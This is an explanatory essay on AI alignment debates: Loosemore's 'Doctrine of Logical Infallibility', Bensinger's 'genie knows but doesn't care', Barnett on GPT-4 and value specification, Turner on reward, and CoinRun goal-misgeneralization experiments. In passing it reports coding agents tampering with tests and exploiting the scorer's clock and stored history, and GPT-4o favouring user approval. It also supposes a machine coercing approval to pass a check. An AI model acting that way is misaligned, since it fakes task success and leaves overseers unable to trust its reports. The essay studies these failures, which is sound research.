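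In Loosemore's main argument, a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that its design may contain mistakes. The programmers' protests against the dopamine drip would be evidence of such a mistake. To carry on regardless, the machine would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. That would contradict what it knows about its own fallibility.

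He traces the mistake to a picture of AI as a logic engine with explicit goal statements. He notes that nobody had built a general intelligence of that kind, whereas about seven billion human minds already worked by balancing many weak constraints at once. In such a mind, a single badly worded goal would have much less power over everything else. Language models are closer to this kind of mind than to a logic engine, since no line of their code states a goal and context affects everything they write. But some still game tests, so this kind of design doesn't rule out literal-minded behaviour.

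Ordinary software suggests another objection. A program that searches for a cancer drug works on a simplified model of cells and can only choose which chemicals to add. It can't decide to kill all the patients, because the model contains no patients. It also isn't obviously easier to build a machine that grasps the literal meaning of "cure cancer" than one that grasps the intended meaning, since both have to interpret a sentence. This objection is a good one for programs with few options. But a coding agent with access to a whole computer has many more, and agents have exploited both the scoring software's clock and the project's stored history.

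### Knowing what was meant and acting on it

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, points out that Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't need a machine that is certain of its conclusions. The machine would understand from its programmers' protests that they now regard the goal as a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they want.

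Loosemore's contradiction therefore arises only if the machine's goal is to do what its programmers intended, because their protest would then be evidence that it was failing. If its goal is to maximise some measure of happiness, the protest is evidence of what the programmers want but not of how to raise the measure.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's objection in 2013 with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which Matthew Barnett published in October 2023, quotes the central step of Bensinger's argument. Programmers have to write the machine's goal while they understand human values only imperfectly. That imperfect understanding still determines what the machine does after the machine has come to understand their values fully. They could tell it to adopt their real values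 once it is clever enough to know them, but they would have to write that instruction in code too, and the early machine couldn't work out what they meant by it.

Barnett adds that Bensinger's genie fails its makers by pursuing exactly the objective they gave it, not by disobeying. He also quotes an analogy from MIRI's research agenda, in which people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't suddenly object to contraception.

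A possible safeguard is to make the machine ask before it acts. Loosemore discusses this as "checking code", which would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains instead of improving the code. Loosemore asks why it would do that before checking with them, as it was supposed to. Loosemore is right that the machine has to ask first if it can't act without approval. But if approval only adds to a score, the machine can also raise the score by forcing people to approve, so the check has the same weakness as the Pump's regret button.

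### What GPT-4 changed

Bensinger's argument assumes that programmers fix the goal before the machine learns much about human values. But language models first learn a great deal about what people want by predicting text, and developers then reward them for particular behaviour. Barnett quotes Bensinger admitting that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

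Barnett distinguishes specifying human values from getting a machine to pursue them. Specifying them requires a function that rates how good an outcome is about as accurately as an ordinary person would. He argues that MIRI's researchers used to describe both tasks as hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares blamed the objective, which left out other things Mickey cared about.

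GPT-4 could answer ethical questions sensibly, and it generally did what people intended instead of what they literally said. Barnett concludes that specifying values is easier than MIRI had suggested, and that the institute's researchers should become somewhat more optimistic. He argues that people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get a usable answer, whereas a machine could understand human values and still lie about them or say nothing. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected AI systems not to understand them.

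In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected superintelligent machines to have trouble predicting human judgements, and that the hard part was shaping their preferences. He saw language models as a small reason for optimism, because developers might find a way to make human-readable sentences central to how a machine thinks. He saw the rise of deep learning as a much bigger reason for pessimism, because its networks are so opaque.

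In another commenter's summary, Barnett's argument was that although human values may be complex, a program that asks GPT what is good is very short. A critic replied that a program that phones a random person and asks the same question would be just as short, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. The response was that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the machine's own thinking.

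That would make the function easier to use, but even a function that answers questions well might fail under strong optimisation. Suppose a model wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000. Someone who asks about a single bad plan will nearly always get the right verdict. A search through a million bad plans will turn up about 1,000 that the model approves, and if any of them scores higher than the best good plan, the search will choose a bad one. Gao and colleagues measured much the same problem in reward models.

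A third commenter argued that the length of a goal's description matters only relative to the alternatives. A model that knows a lot about the world needs little extra information to pick out "what the user wants", but it may need even less to pick out "what the tests check". Suppose both goals fit the training data, and each extra bit in a goal's description halves the chance that training produces it. If the intended goal takes 30 bits and the literal one 20, the literal one is about 1,000 times as likely. If more knowledge shortens both descriptions by 10 bits, the ratio stays the same.

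This calculation supports Barnett's argument somewhat more than it appears to. Without any knowledge of people, the intended goal might take a million bits to specify, and training would have practically no chance of finding it. Pretraining could therefore have made the task difficult rather than hopeless. The calculation also treats goals as picked at random, whereas real training starts from a model that already imitates helpful people fairly well, which could favour the intended goal.

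### Whether training instils even the literal objective

Bensinger's genie pursues the objective it received. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner questions whether trained systems do. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. A reward optimiser rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would take the reward without eating the pizza if it could.

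Turner's argument is about what the reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, each parameter changes by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, R \, \frac{\partial \ln \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the action $a$ that the agent took in situation $s$, and $R$ is the reward that followed. The reward sets the size of the change and doesn't have to be among the network's inputs. Training strengthens whatever made the rewarded action likely, which may have been an attraction to pizza, a habit of turning left or an attempt to get reward.

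A note from September 2023 limits the argument to methods like this one, which don't use a model of the world to plan. MuZero, by contrast, plans by searching for sequences of actions with high predicted reward, so reward is part of its target by design.

Turner argued that training doesn't reliably instil its objective, and used this to dispute predictions that reinforcement learning would, by its nature, produce machines whose goal is reward. Yudkowsky and Soares agree about training, but in their 2025 book they treat its unreliability as a cause for alarm. If they are right, even developers who wrote a perfect objective couldn't count on getting a machine that pursued it.

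*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses a human version of the problem. When parents punish a small child for stealing a cookie, the child could learn "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". Alexander imagines a child who always gets caught, even when it expects to get away with it. That child might learn "never steal" for life. Yudkowsky replies, in what he calls a facile answer, that the Soviet Union tried to shape people this way and failed because people have innate instincts. Both replies suggest that the outcome depends on what the learner brings to the training, as well as on the punishments.

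Coding agents complicate Turner's view. His definition concerns only what an agent chooses, so an agent can be a reward optimiser without representing reward. An agent that tampers with a test instead of fixing the bug is choosing something like reward without doing the task. But agents also tamper with tests in evaluations, where no training reward follows. They may have learned to pursue passing tests for its own sake, because this led to reward in training.

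### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested what an agent learns when two goals earn the same reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route, but in training the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end.

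The reward was correct, but in training it did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They found similar results in other games.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
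| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line | Red line and yellow gem | Usually chose the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the game with keys and chests, only opening a chest earned a reward, and each chest used up one key. Collecting every key made sense when keys were scarce, but when there were twice as many keys as chests, half the keys were useless.

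The CoinRun agent's new behaviour scores badly on its reward because the agent runs past the coin, the only thing that earns it points. This differs from specification gaming, where the behaviour scores well, as the boat's did in CoastRunners.

The same training gave two parts of one agent different goals, although the reward was for the coin. The *actor*, which chooses moves, had learned to go right, while the *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow, had learned to value the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest near that wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases, moving away from the place its critic rated most highly.

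Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin was moved. An agent that ignored the coin and missed it in half of those levels would lose the reward in only 1 training level in 100. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

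The 2% result is surprising compared with Waterbirds, where 5% of the training pictures broke the pattern and the classifier still relied heavily on the background. One possible reason is that a network can memorise those 240 pictures, whereas memorising is harder in a game that keeps generating levels.

The experiment also shows why success rates can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the standard agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind it. A revised agent went back for the coin in that situation, and got it in 65.42% of levels overall.

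Varied training is a practical remedy when designers know which two goals to separate, but they have to think of moving the coin, just as the Pump's user had to think of ruling out explosions.

### Where the two sides part

CoinRun supports the claim that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the right goal, but it can't settle the argument about language models. Its agent learned about coins only from levels in which the coin and the wall always appeared together. A language model has read a great deal about what people want from a race or a bug fix before anyone rewards it for anything, but that knowledge may not govern what it does afterwards.

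In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett argues that GPT-4's good behaviour more plausibly generalises in the natural way, as one would expect of a person's, although GPT-4 might merely predict human morality without caring about it. Results from coding agents are mixed. Strict instructions almost stopped GPT-5 from gaming short problems with conflicting tests, so it was able to act on what it understood, but it still gamed about half of the software repairs.

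The two sides also disagree about whether further optimisation would override good behaviour. Vojta Kovarik, a commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepts that current language models care about people's preferences. He questions whether powerful systems would care *robustly*, which would require them to generalise correctly instead of, say, maximising human approval, and to keep behaving well under much stronger optimisation. After the GPT-4o update, the model did put users' approval ahead of their preferences, although the change in training was modest.

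How much robustness people need depends on what they ask a system to do. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the aim should be a system that follows instructions safely, not one that optimises the world according to its own values. On this view, the system most needs a motivation to reject options for going rogue, which leaves more room for error in everything else. Yudkowsky also wants simpler targets than human morality, such as having little impact and accepting correction. He argues that language models won't have learned these values from human text because people don't hold them. A commenter replied that people write about them, so a model can learn the concepts. Knowing the concepts may be enough to describe the target in training, but it leaves open whether the model would adopt it.

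Kovarik has said that they would become more optimistic if developers could make language models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, without filtering inputs or outputs. Another commenter asked what it would mean to say that a model "only predicts" human preferences, and what evidence could show it. Pessimists who can't answer this are relying on a distinction that no observation could test.

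Langosco and colleagues offer a partial answer for simple agents. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals, with how probable it would be under an arbitrary, unoptimised rule:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

If this holds for the path $\tau$ and the agent still earns little reward, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid, a path to the goal's old location was several million times as probable under the first description, while a path from an agent that was merely lost was more probable under the second. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so nobody can simply apply it to a language model.

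In a more practical test, researchers would give copies of one pretrained model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks with loopholes, then measure how accurately each copy can say what the user wants and how often it acts accordingly. If the answers stayed accurate while the behaviour got worse, that would support the view that knowledge and motivation are separate. If copies that understood the user better also gamed less, even after much more training, that would support Barnett's view. The tasks would need to give the model good reason to think that nobody will check its work, because a model that expects to get caught behaves the same whether it has learned to do what the user wants or only to avoid getting caught.
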